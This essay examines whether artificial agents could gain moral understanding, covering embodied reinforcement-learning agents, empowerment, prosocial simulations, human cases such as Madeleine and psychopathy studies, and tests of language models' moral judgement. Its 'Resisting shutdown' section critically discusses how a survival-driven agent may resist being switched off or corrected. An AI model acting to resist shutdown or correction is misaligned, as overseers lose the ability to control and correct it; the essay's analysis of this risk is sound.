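In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (October 2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues turn two of Heidegger's concepts into conditions on a learning agent. They later revised the paper as *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. An agent here has sensors, a policy that selects an action for each observation, and actuators that carry out the action.

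They define being-in-the-world to mean that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment, so events there can change them. Nothing on the board can damage a chess program, but an agent that is in the world might lose a limb or need to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The researchers call an agent vulnerable to the extent that such changes make its end more likely. They think engineers should accept some vulnerability, because protecting an agent from every change for the worse would also prevent most changes for the better.

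Their version of being-towards-death is that some states end the agent for good. In most simulations, "death" just starts another round. A mortal agent, as they define it, gets no such reset, and it drifts towards its end unless it acts to prevent it, as an animal starves unless it eats. Actions differ in how hard they are to undo, and death is the extreme case. For example, it is easier to put the lid back on a glass jar than to repair a smashed one. Under these conditions, they argue, an agent needs a homeostatic drive. A homeostatic agent is an artificial agent whose goal is to keep its internal states within the limits it needs to keep functioning.

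These definitions keep Heidegger's words but leave out much of what he meant. An office printer has sensors, a simple policy and actuators, and a paper jam changes what it can do, so it meets the first condition to some degree. It meets the second if nobody will repair it. Heidegger explicitly denies that being in the world is like water being in a glass, but a printer is in the office in much that way. The researchers anticipate part of this objection, saying that they use being-towards-death as a "useful mnemonic" for a formal property and make no metaphysical claim. That is a reasonable way to borrow a term, but Heidegger's arguments about care then do not automatically apply to their agents.

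Being able to die also doesn't give an agent a drive to live, as the printer shows. The researchers, following Spinoza, say that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist. Evolution explains this drive in animals, because those that made no effort to stay alive left few descendants. An engineer would have to build the drive into a machine or let a similar process of selection produce it.

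### Empowerment

An agent that has to survive in an unpredictable world cannot know exactly what it will need, so it does well to keep its options open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say that it is, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment is a measure of this kind of preparedness. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states, as far as its sensors can detect them. For actions *A* and future states *S′*,

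empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S′*) = max [*H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*)].

Here *H*(*S′*) is the uncertainty about the future state, and *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions.

Suppose a robot in a lift can press one of four buttons, each of which reliably takes it to a different floor. Knowing the button then removes all uncertainty about the floor, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the robot is equally likely to press each button. With *N* reachable floors, the result is log₂ *N* bits, which agrees with *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026).

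- When the buttons lead to four different floors, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- If a fault makes two of the buttons duplicate the other two, the robot can reach only two floors, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- If every button takes it to the basement, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Empowerment measures the robot's control over which floor it reaches, rather than the variety of floors it could reach. If the robot has the same four buttons but the lift goes to one of the four floors at random, whichever button the robot presses, it could still end up on any floor. Its empowerment is zero, though, because the button carries no information about the floor.

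A dead agent has zero empowerment because its actions can no longer make any difference, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. An agent that maximises its empowerment will therefore tend to avoid dying, even if it has no separate instruction to stay alive. It will also tend to avoid situations that leave it with few options.

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that such agents could come to care for others. Their argument is roughly this:

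1. Over a long life, a mortal agent does best by keeping its options open.
2. Other agents can widen or narrow those options.
3. Where agents depend on one another, cooperation usually opens up more options than conflict does.
4. So the agent has reason to keep the others alive and capable.

They add that the boundary of the self is not fixed. An agent that is part of its environment may come to treat whatever it can predict and coordinate with, including other agents, as part of itself. Looking after those agents would then be a way of looking after itself.

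The third premise is often true, but it has important exceptions. An obedient servant gives his master more control over the future than a colleague who makes up her own mind, so an agent that wants control may prefer servants. The idea of an expanding self has a similar problem, since it favours those who are reliable and easy to coordinate with, and people often most need moral consideration when they are neither. The single-agent definition of empowerment also does not extend directly to several interacting agents, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out.

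### Feeding a hungry partner

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations in support of their view, the most relevant of which are in Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). The design comes from experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the partner, which has none and can only wait. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and at every step a well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps, the round ends.

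The possessor's reward depends on its drive, a number that measures how far it is from the state it prefers. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a longer version of the study, give enough detail to work out the values. The drive is about 0.05 when an agent is well fed and 3.00 when it is hungry, and the possessor earns reward by reducing it. The researchers compared four conditions, with 20 runs each:

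- The possessor knew nothing of the partner's state and had only its own drive.
- It could observe whether the partner was hungry, but its drive was still only its own.
- It could not observe the partner, but its drive included half of the partner's.
- It could observe the partner, and its drive also included half of the partner's.

The possessor learned to keep both agents fed only when its drive included the partner's. When the possessor is well fed and the partner is hungry, adding half the partner's drive brings the possessor's total to 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. Eating leaves the total unchanged, while passing the food lowers it to about 0.08, unless the possessor becomes hungry at that step. Without the added term, passing the food brings the possessor no benefit and exposes it to the risk of hunger. If the possessor could also observe its partner, it passed food more selectively, when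 the partner needed it; otherwise, it simply passed food often.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in a corridor, where the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it to the partner, and in an open field, where either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. In the longer study they also removed direct access to the partner's state. Instead, each agent displayed an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its hunger. The possessor learned from its own case which expressions went with which states, and used this to infer the partner's state. In the corridor, pairs with a trained possessor lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor only observed the partner's expression or the state inferred from it. They lasted about 2,150 steps when the partner's inferred need entered the possessor's drive, and between 2,600 and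 2,800 when the possessor both observed and shared the need. Sharing the need also helped when the possessor had not learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and leave it for further study.

This way of reading expressions is close to the theory of empathy that Heidegger rejected. It works in the simulation because the programmers gave both agents the same link between hunger and expression, so the agents could identify each other's needs without anything like being-with.

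The results are also less favourable to Christov-Moore and colleagues than they suggest. Need and vulnerability alone did not produce helping, even though the partner's starvation ended the round for both agents. Helping appeared when the researchers added the partner's drive to the possessor's, which in this design amounts to rewarding the possessor directly for feeding the partner. The simulation shows that shared need can produce helping once an agent has it, but not that vulnerable agents would come to share needs by themselves. The agents were also not mortal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense, since the simulation reset after each round.

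Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller version by hand to trace the cause. His planner scores only the possessor's own predicted internal state, and the partner's distress enters that state multiplied by a factor λ. In a one-step version of the task, the possessor switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. Helping leaves the possessor with less energy (0.54 instead of 0.79) and the partner with more (0.44 instead of 0.19). The helping stopped when Sanyal cut the connection or fed it false information about the partner.

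In a corridor where staying alive took little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough for the possessor to fetch food for its partner. When Sanyal made the agents use more energy and changed how much the food provided, no value of λ he tried led to a rescue. Sanyal denies that his agents have empathy or altruism. He also points out that setting λ to zero removes the only way information about the partner could affect the planner's score, so his experiment cannot show that observation never leads to helping in richer systems.

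These experiments do illustrate the difference between registering a need and being moved by it, which Véliz's argument also relied on. But giving a machine its own hunger is only one way to move it. Programmers can also reward an agent with no needs of its own for its partner's welfare.

### The agent and its pet

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a study in which, as they describe it, an agent gives up some of its own freedom for another without any explicit goal of helping. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave their agents no external reward. What the agents maximise is variety, measured at each step as

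α × (uncertainty of the agent's next action) + β × (uncertainty of the next state, given that action),

with later steps counting for less. An agent of this kind eats when its energy is low because a dead agent has no variety ahead of it.

In the pet study, an agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random. The agent can go anywhere, but a fence confines the pet. The agent can open or close the fence by visiting a lever in one corner. When α = 1 and β = 0, only the variety of the agent's own actions counts, so the agent uses the lever as one more thing to do. As a result, the fence is open about half the time and the pet stays mostly on the side where it started. The agent leaves the fence open more as β increases, and nearly all the time at β = 1. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism because the agent gives up some variety in its own actions and the pet gains room to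 move.

However, the researchers included the pet's location in the agent's state, so a wandering pet made the agent's future more varied. A ball rolling at random would presumably have had the same effect. In another experiment in the same paper, agents with β above zero could be attracted to a room that moved them at random whatever they did, unless they planned far enough ahead for finding food to matter. This suggests that they seek unpredictability rather than the good of another creature. The agent would also have no reason to close the fence if the pet were frightened and wanted to stay inside.

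The study also does not support the argument about empowerment, because its agents maximise variety and empowerment requires control. An agent seeking control over the pet's location might do better to stay by the lever, where it could decide each time whether to let the pet out. Christov-Moore and colleagues say their proposal could use either drive, but an agent may treat its pet very differently depending on which drive it has.

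### Is it moral concern?

An artificial agent that helped people because its own survival depended on them would resemble Kant's self-interested shopkeeper. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) uses Heidegger's notion of care to argue that we are drawn to what we care about before we calculate its usefulness, as when people fall in love. Care in that sense could not begin with an estimate of how much a person adds to one's options.

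The reply is that a motive's origin differs from its content. Parental care probably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but a father who gets up at night to comfort his baby isn't thinking about his genes. Similarly, an agent might start to help others because it benefits from doing so and end up caring about them directly. That is possible, but we would need evidence that it kept helping after it stopped benefiting. The researchers mention care for the elderly as one use for their agents. But the people who most need care, such as a dying woman, can do very little to widen a robot's options, so the argument from empowerment gives the robot the least reason to look after them.

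An agent that shares its partner's distress comes closer to caring about the partner. But it would be just as relieved if it stopped registering the distress as if the distress ended, like someone who crosses the street to avoid seeing a beggar. If Sanyal's possessor had been able to cut the connection itself, its own score would have given it a reason to do so. A mother would probably refuse a pill that ended her worry by making her indifferent to her sick child, because she wants the child to get well, not just to feel better herself. None of these simulations lets an agent choose whether to keep registering its partner's distress.

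Even genuine concern would not be moral understanding. An agent that shares one partner's hunger might take food from a third agent to feed that partner, because its drive would give it no reason not to. If the care robot shared the distress of both the mother and her daughter, it would have reason to betray the secret whenever this calmed the daughter and the mother did not find out. The agents in these studies learn when to pass on food, but the studies test none of the abilities on Hills's list.

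### Resisting shutdown

An agent with a drive to survive may also resist when people try to switch it off or correct it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* acknowledges this risk but argues that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. It also argues that mortal agents would learn to be cautious about anything irreversible, which would make them less likely to risk disastrous outcomes.

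This caution could work against the agents' owners. The paper defines death from the agent's point of view, as being unable to act or recover by itself, even if somebody else could restore it. By that definition, switching the agent off overnight may count as death even if its owner plans to restart it in the morning. The more an agent has learned to avoid irreversible losses, the more reason it has to resist being switched off.

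A machine that shared our vulnerability would not necessarily share our priorities either. People are all mortal, yet they fight over food and water, often because they could die without them. Some people give up their lives for others because they care about something more than their own survival. An agent that protected people only to prolong its own existence would have no such reason to let them switch it off, and the researchers cite no experiment in which a mortal agent allowed this.

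## Human cases with limited bodies, emotions or social contact

Stahl claims that moral understanding requires a body, emotions and equal standing in conversation. Nobody can yet test this by taking a machine that lives among people as one of them and removing only its body or only its emotions, but illness, injury and conditions present from birth have done something similar to human beings. If Stahl is right, people who have much less of one of the three should have less moral understanding. If some of them understand as well as anybody else, the requirement is either false or weaker than it sounds.

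### Madeleine

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes a patient he calls Madeleine, who came to his hospital at sixty. She had cerebral palsy and had been blind from birth. Her family had looked after her all her life, and she had never used her hands, even to read Braille. Yet Sacks found her fluent, intelligent and very well read. Everything she knew about the world beyond her body had come from conversation and books that other people read to her.

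The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used Madeleine as a counterexample to Dreyfus's view that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. Lenat thought that if she could master a language with so little use of her body, a computer could too. Harry Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but not about computers, because he thought nobody knew how to socialise a computer.

Collins's reading depends on a distinction he draws in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) between a community and its members. A community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but an individual can learn the language without having such a body. Lions have no use for chairs, so a community of talking lions would have no word for them. But Collins thought that a lion cub that could learn to talk and grew up among people would learn to speak about chairs as we do, even though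 its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one. Madeleine could talk about walking because the people around her walked. In *The New Orthodoxy* (2008), Collins suggests that the minimum a body needs to learn a language might be a brain, a larynx and ears, or their equivalents, though he leaves the list open to debate.

Sacks tells the story for a different reason. He found that Madeleine's hands could feel normally, and suspected she had never learned to use them because others had always done everything for her. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. One day, hungry and impatient, she reached out and took a bagel. She went on to explore objects and faces with her hands, and then to model heads in clay. She had been able to talk about bagels for decades, so there was something she had not got from language.

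Collins and Evans (2015, *Expertise Revisited I*) admit that Sacks's account is not a reliable source for their purposes, since he was not investigating how much she understood. He also didn't test her moral understanding. She probably understood why it is wrong to hit someone, but she had sixty years of company and could feel pain, hunger and affection. Her case counts against the claim that understanding requires an active body, but it provides very little evidence about whether something with no body could understand.

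### Talking physics without doing it

Collins calls what Madeleine had interactional expertise. People with this expertise can speak the language of a practice fluently and make sound judgements about it because they have spent a long time talking with its practitioners, even if they cannot do any of it themselves. Someone who can do the work has contributory expertise.

Collins came to the term through his fieldwork among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to nearly the level the project needed, and that the full detector would gain the remaining sensitivity simply by being a hundred times longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the instrument. It had not, but the full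 detector would have to. He then asked whether this change might introduce new kinds of noise. Barish agreed that it might, but considered such noise a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental problem.

Collins had never built a detector, but he saw which fact mattered. Dreyfus thought this kind of ability required long involvement in a practice. Collins had help, because he was defending the position of a dissatisfied scientist on the project, but he had to understand that position well enough to know what to ask next.

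Collins and Evans then proposed the strong interactional hypothesis, that a person with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no test based on language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. They call this a bold conjecture and say that in 2007 they did not really believe it.

### Imitation games

To test the idea, Collins and his colleagues adapted Turing's test, also called the imitation game. They replaced the computer with a person who pretends to belong to the judge's group, while the other player really belongs to it. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has probably learned to talk as members of the group do.

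In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins and his co-authors report that colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision. Collins attributes this to a lifetime surrounded by the talk of people who see colours. He also took a test himself, in which nine gravitational-wave researchers compared his answers to a set of questions with those of a real physicist. According to Jim Giles in *Nature* (*Sociologist fools physics judges*, 2006), seven could not tell which was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins. However, the test excluded mathematical questions, the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and Collins had spent nearly a decade among these physicists.

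Collins then tested people who had been blind since early childhood. *Interactional Imogen* (2020) gives an example of a question a sighted judge might ask them: how far over the line must a tennis ball land before the umpire can clearly see that it is out? Sighted judges found it very hard to identify blind people who pretended to be sighted, while blind judges easily caught sighted people who pretended to be blind. Collins thinks this is because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, but few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people.

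An independent experiment gave a less favourable result. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud as they imagined crossing a road at traffic lights. Each did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Some judges were sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get about.

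The researchers measured how well the judges could tell genuine descriptions from pretended ones by

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the proportion of genuine descriptions that judges accept, *F* is the proportion of pretended ones that they accept, and *z* converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. A judge who is only guessing accepts both kinds equally often, so *d*′ is zero.

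| Judges | *d*′ when sighted people pretended to be blind | *d*′ when blind people pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 136 sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 39 mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Based on Collins's findings, the sighted judges should have scored about zero in the right-hand column, but they scored 0.67. At that level, a judge with no bias towards either answer would be right about 63% of the time. Only the blind judges could not reliably detect blind pretenders. Arsal and colleagues still conclude that people can acquire the relevant knowledge by immersion. But their results suggest that immersion in the language of sighted people did not remove every detectable difference between blind and sighted people, even though the judges could not ask questions, which probably made pretending easier.

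These games show whether someone can talk like a member of a group, which is an imperfect test of moral understanding. A blind woman might describe how a sighted person crosses the road slightly wrongly and still understand why drivers should stop for pedestrians. A study by Judy Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing what Hills means by understanding, because it examined whether people could reason about colour. The researchers compared 20 people who had been blind from birth with 19 sighted people, and found that the blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). They could also reason about invented objects, such as whether two of the same kind were likely to be the same colour. If people can learn from talk how a thing's colour depends on what it is and what it is for, they may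 be able to learn much about betrayal without having suffered it.

Collins doubts that talk could let someone imagine childbirth or torture as those who have been through them remember them. But he thinks fluent speakers have a kind of knowledge that lies between having an experience and knowing a list of facts about it. Véliz could still insist that someone who has never felt any pain cannot understand cruelty. These experiments can't test that claim, since everyone in them had presumably felt pain.

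### What Selinger and Dreyfus replied

The philosopher Evan Selinger valued Collins's evidence but thought it showed less than Collins claimed. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), an exchange between Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, Selinger argues that the body matters for learning a first language. He challenges Collins to explain how something without a body could become fluent in any language. Madeleine's body had a front and a back, and she could move a little and respond emotionally to other people. Collins himself was already an English-speaking adult when he met his first gravitational-wave physicist.

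Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he replied that the body Selinger's argument requires is only "a vestigial thing", and that it would be more useful to find out whether and how a person's ability to join a society declines as their body becomes more limited. The decisive experiment would be monstrous. As Guo (2026) describes it in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, researchers would have to keep a baby unconscious from birth in a machine that blocked almost all sensation, with Collins's voice as its only social contact, and see whether it learned to talk.

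Dreyfus thought that both men had a point but that Collins had missed how much full understanding depends on bodily engagement. He said that someone might master the way surgeons talk but would not understand surgery without being able to tell thousands of cuts apart and judge which was appropriate. Collins answered that one could learn to discuss the value and purpose of all those cuts without being able to recognise them. They seem to mean different things by "understand". A hospital ethicist who cannot tell one incision from another may still see clearly why a surgeon should not operate without consent, so Dreyfus's example is less persuasive for morality than for surgery. It would be more relevant if moral understanding consisted mainly in noticing things on the spot, such as when a patient nods without taking anything in.

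Guo also questions whether something that has never balanced could understand justice, if people understand justice partly as a kind of balance and know balance from standing upright and carrying things. The metaphor may have arisen this way, but a child who complains that her brother got the bigger slice of cake is not obviously thinking about balance, and people can explain why the split is unfair without mentioning it.

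In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins partly withdraws his support for Lenat. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, often with as much attention as a child gets, yet none has learned to talk. He concludes that learning a human language takes a human kind of brain, which evolved together with human bodies. Madeleine had such a brain, but a computer does not start with one. He therefore now distinguishes the individual body, which may be very limited, from the species body, which shaped the brain. He also allows that a learner might need what he calls a generalised body, with senses of movement, gravity, and up and down, though he thinks nobody has yet established this.

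The evolution of human brains in active bodies explains where Madeleine's ability came from, but it does not show that every such ability must have the same origin. Collins says that a machine that mimicked the human brain closely enough might learn a culture through language alone. His revised view therefore leaves engineers to work out what sort of brain to build, and it supports requiring a body only if they cannot solve that problem without one.

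Collins was more definite about society. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (online 2007, print 2008), he predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody found a way to embed it in lived social life. He expected a minimal body to be enough. Instead of holding a conversation, the judge in his test could ask a person and a machine to edit short passages. One of his examples is "My spell-checker will correct weerd processor but won't correct world processor." A good editor leaves both odd phrases alone, because the sentence is about them. Collins thought that to do this reliably, a machine would have to follow the argument as a member of the language community does. Language models can now handle sentences like this one, but whether that counts against his prediction depends on whether their training is a kind of embedding.

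### Psychopathy and the rules of the classroom

People with psychopathy typically feel little guilt, fear or concern for others, although many are intelligent and talk well. If moral understanding requires emotions, they should have trouble with it. Psychologists have tested this with a task based on Elliot Turiel's research on how children think about rules. From about the age of four, most children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. They treat hitting as a moral wrong and talking in class as a breach of convention.

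James Blair gave such a test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals, and reported the results in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). The other patients drew the distinction but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths said that even breaches of convention would still be wrong if the teacher permitted them, the opposite of Blair's prediction that they would treat moral wrongs as mere conventions. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

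If the answers were sincere, these men knew that talking in class was against the rules but did not understand what kind of rule it was. By Hills's standard this would be a failure of understanding, because they could not tell how the teacher's permission should change the verdict. But Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show how well they had learned society's rules because they hoped to be released, in which case the test measured what they thought the staff wanted to hear.

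In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive. They gave 109 prison inmates a list of acts and told them in advance that half were morally wrong, meaning wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. An inmate who called everything morally wrong would therefore misclassify half the list. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. Some components of psychopathy predicted performance, but so did IQ. The researchers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

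With this design, however, an inmate could do well by remembering which acts other people condemn most strongly, without understanding why. He would then resemble the care robot with a stored list of verdicts. The study is therefore better evidence that psychopaths can identify moral wrongs than that they understand them.

Later reviews also give little support to the idea that psychopaths are morally blind. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined the results of many studies in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* and found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement or reasoning. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reviewed research using the standard psychopathy checklist and found little support for the common belief that high scorers have no conscience.

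These findings count against the view that moral understanding needs a normal amount of guilt and sympathy. But psychopaths still get angry, bored and frustrated, and they want things for themselves. Most of this research also concerns whether they are dangerous or responsible for their crimes, and it does not show whether something that had never felt anything could learn why cruelty is wrong.

### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

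Damage to the front of the brain, particularly the part just above the eyes, can make people's emotional responses much weaker while leaving their intelligence and speech intact. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man who had lost part of this region in his thirties, when surgeons removed a tumour. He then made disastrous decisions about business and marriage, but he could still discuss moral dilemmas at a normal or better level and think of good ways to deal with social problems that the researchers described to him.

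*Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy. One was run over by a car when she was fifteen months old, and the other had a brain tumour removed when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well. But both lied and stole, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. When the researchers asked them to reason about moral dilemmas, they answered at a level typical of young children and focused mainly on avoiding punishment.

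The obvious interpretation is that people need normal emotional responses to learn morality but can keep what they have learned after losing some of them. This fits Stahl's view of how people become moral agents. It also counts against the stronger view that an agent understands morality only while it has the right feelings. The man with the tumour seems to have kept his moral understanding after his emotions changed, although he had acquired it before.

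Two cases are limited evidence, but *Arrested Development* (Taber-Thomas and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar contrast in a larger but still small group. Patients with early damage were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting people for their own benefit, while patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts, as most people do.

It is also hard to conclude that emotion made the difference, because the two patients in the 1999 study had trouble learning from reward and punishment in general, including in a card game for money. A child who does not learn from being told off may miss most of what her parents try to teach her, whatever she feels about other people. If so, the damage blocked the usual way children learn, and a machine that learned in some other way might not have the same problem. We cannot tell from the studies whether it would,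 because they compare human brains with one another.

### Unequal standing and a new language

Equal standing in conversation is easier to assess, because societies have often denied it to large numbers of people. Collins refers to W. E. B. Du Bois's idea of double consciousness, which holds that black Americans had to know the world of white people as well as their own. Black servants had to understand their employers' households to do their jobs, while their employers had no comparable need to understand them. Enslaved people understood the morality of promises and cruelty, many of them better than their owners, even though their owners refused to argue with them as equals. But they did have equal standing among their own families and friends, so their case does not show that someone could understand morality without ever having it.

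People who have had company but little shared language are much rarer. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had developed at home. Then new schools in Managua brought deaf children together. The pupils combined their gestures into a simple sign language, and the children who joined them in the 1980s turned it into a richer one. The older signers had learned the language when it still had few signs for thinking, knowing and believing.

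In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared signers from these two cohorts using picture stories that required very little language. A story might show a boy putting away a toy and leaving, and then his brother moving it. The participant has to choose the picture that shows where the boy will look when he comes back. Children usually learn by about the age of five that he will look where he left it. Most of the older signers, who were in their twenties, chose wrongly, while the younger signers did much better. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states from the younger cohort, and they also did better at the stories.

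The older signers had bodies, families and emotions, and had lived among other people for more than twenty years, but this was not enough on this test. The result supports Collins's emphasis on language and makes it less likely that people pick up everything important about one another just by living together. Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) found similar difficulties in deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a sign language and used their own gestures.

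Understanding false beliefs matters for some moral judgements. In *The Accidental Transgressor* (2011), Melanie Killen and colleagues told children about a pupil who tidies the classroom and throws away a paper bag without knowing it contains a classmate's cake. Children who failed tests of false belief were more likely to think the pupil had meant harm. An adult with the same difficulty might blame Stahl's startled man on the pavement for an accident.

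However, Pyers and Senghas did not ask the signers any moral questions, and they studied fewer than twenty people. The signers may also have handled other people's mistaken beliefs better in daily life than in the picture stories. Blair found in 1996 that autistic children who failed false-belief tests could still distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. So the older signers may have known that it was wrong to hit someone, and had trouble mainly with cases that depended on what the other person believed.

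## Tests of moral judgement in language models

Everyone in these human studies had a body and had lived among other people. A language model has no body and did not grow up in a family, so a model that judges moral cases well would challenge Stahl more directly than any of those participants. In some experiments, people compare human and model answers without knowing which is which. In others, researchers change the details of a case to see whether a model's answer changes when the morally relevant details change and stays the same otherwise.

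### Which one is the human being?

Stahl saw no reason why a machine that passed Turing's original test would fail the moral one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the original test and gave each interrogator up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. The participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 online workers, and the results cover 1,023 games.

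Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes a few words at a time and does not pretend to know much. An interrogator guessing at random would have chosen the machine half the time.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human being |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
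| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences. Questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine, so a machine can evidently chat about such experience for a few minutes without having any. Interrogators did better when they said something bizarre and watched the reaction.

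The students had an advantage because they shared a campus with the human players and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. When GPT-4.5 had no persona, students judged it to be the human in 28% of games, compared with 42% for the online workers. This fits the idea that people who share a world recognise each other more easily, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. When GPT-4.5 had the persona, students still picked it as the human over their classmates in 69% of games.

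These results are weak evidence about moral understanding. Participants did not have to discuss morality, and a typical game lasted only eight messages. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate but is very unlikely to have improved the model's grasp of right and wrong. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI system would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly measure intelligence. Collins could also object that five minutes of small talk is not the well-designed test he had in mind.

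### Better answers that people could still recognise

Aharoni and colleagues asked about morality, and they separated the quality of the answers from who wrote them. They used ten actions from Aharoni's earlier research with Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A group of 68 students on an introductory philosophy course explained why the actions were or were not wrong. The researchers picked the best of the students' explanations but used the first answer GPT-4 gave.

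A sample of 286 American adults then compared the two answers for each action on ten qualities. They were not told that a machine had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed it. A typical reader judged GPT-4's answer more intelligent in three more pairs than the student's. GPT-4 led by two pairs for rationality and for agreement, and by one for trustworthiness, fairness and virtue, but had no lead for compassion. Readers therefore preferred GPT-4's answers by a modest but consistent margin, and it passed the comparative test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed.

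Next, the researchers told readers that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. The typical reader was right about seven pairs out of ten, so GPT-4 failed the version of the test that depends on imitation. About 70% of readers said they had recognised the chatbot by its word choice, and as many mentioned length. In the answers about the robbery, the student wrote that the robber had taken money from "a hard-working person", a detail not in the question, while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". These answers are easy to tell apart, but the difference doesn't show that either writer failed to understand why robbery is wrong.

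A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style also explains why readers rated the machine more highly. This is plausible, since the readers had only a few sentences to judge from. The actions were also easy to judge. Someone can condemn armed robbery, and give a respectable reason, just by remembering what people usually say about it.

### A newspaper ethicist

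*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but there was no significant difference in nuance. In another part of the research, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants by small margins.

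The researchers wrote in their preprint that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Scientific American reported this claim alongside the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's warning that people should be skeptical of such investigations. The published title refers more cautiously to *perceived* expertise. Readers may like advice that mentions every point of view and offends nobody, even when the right advice would be blunt.

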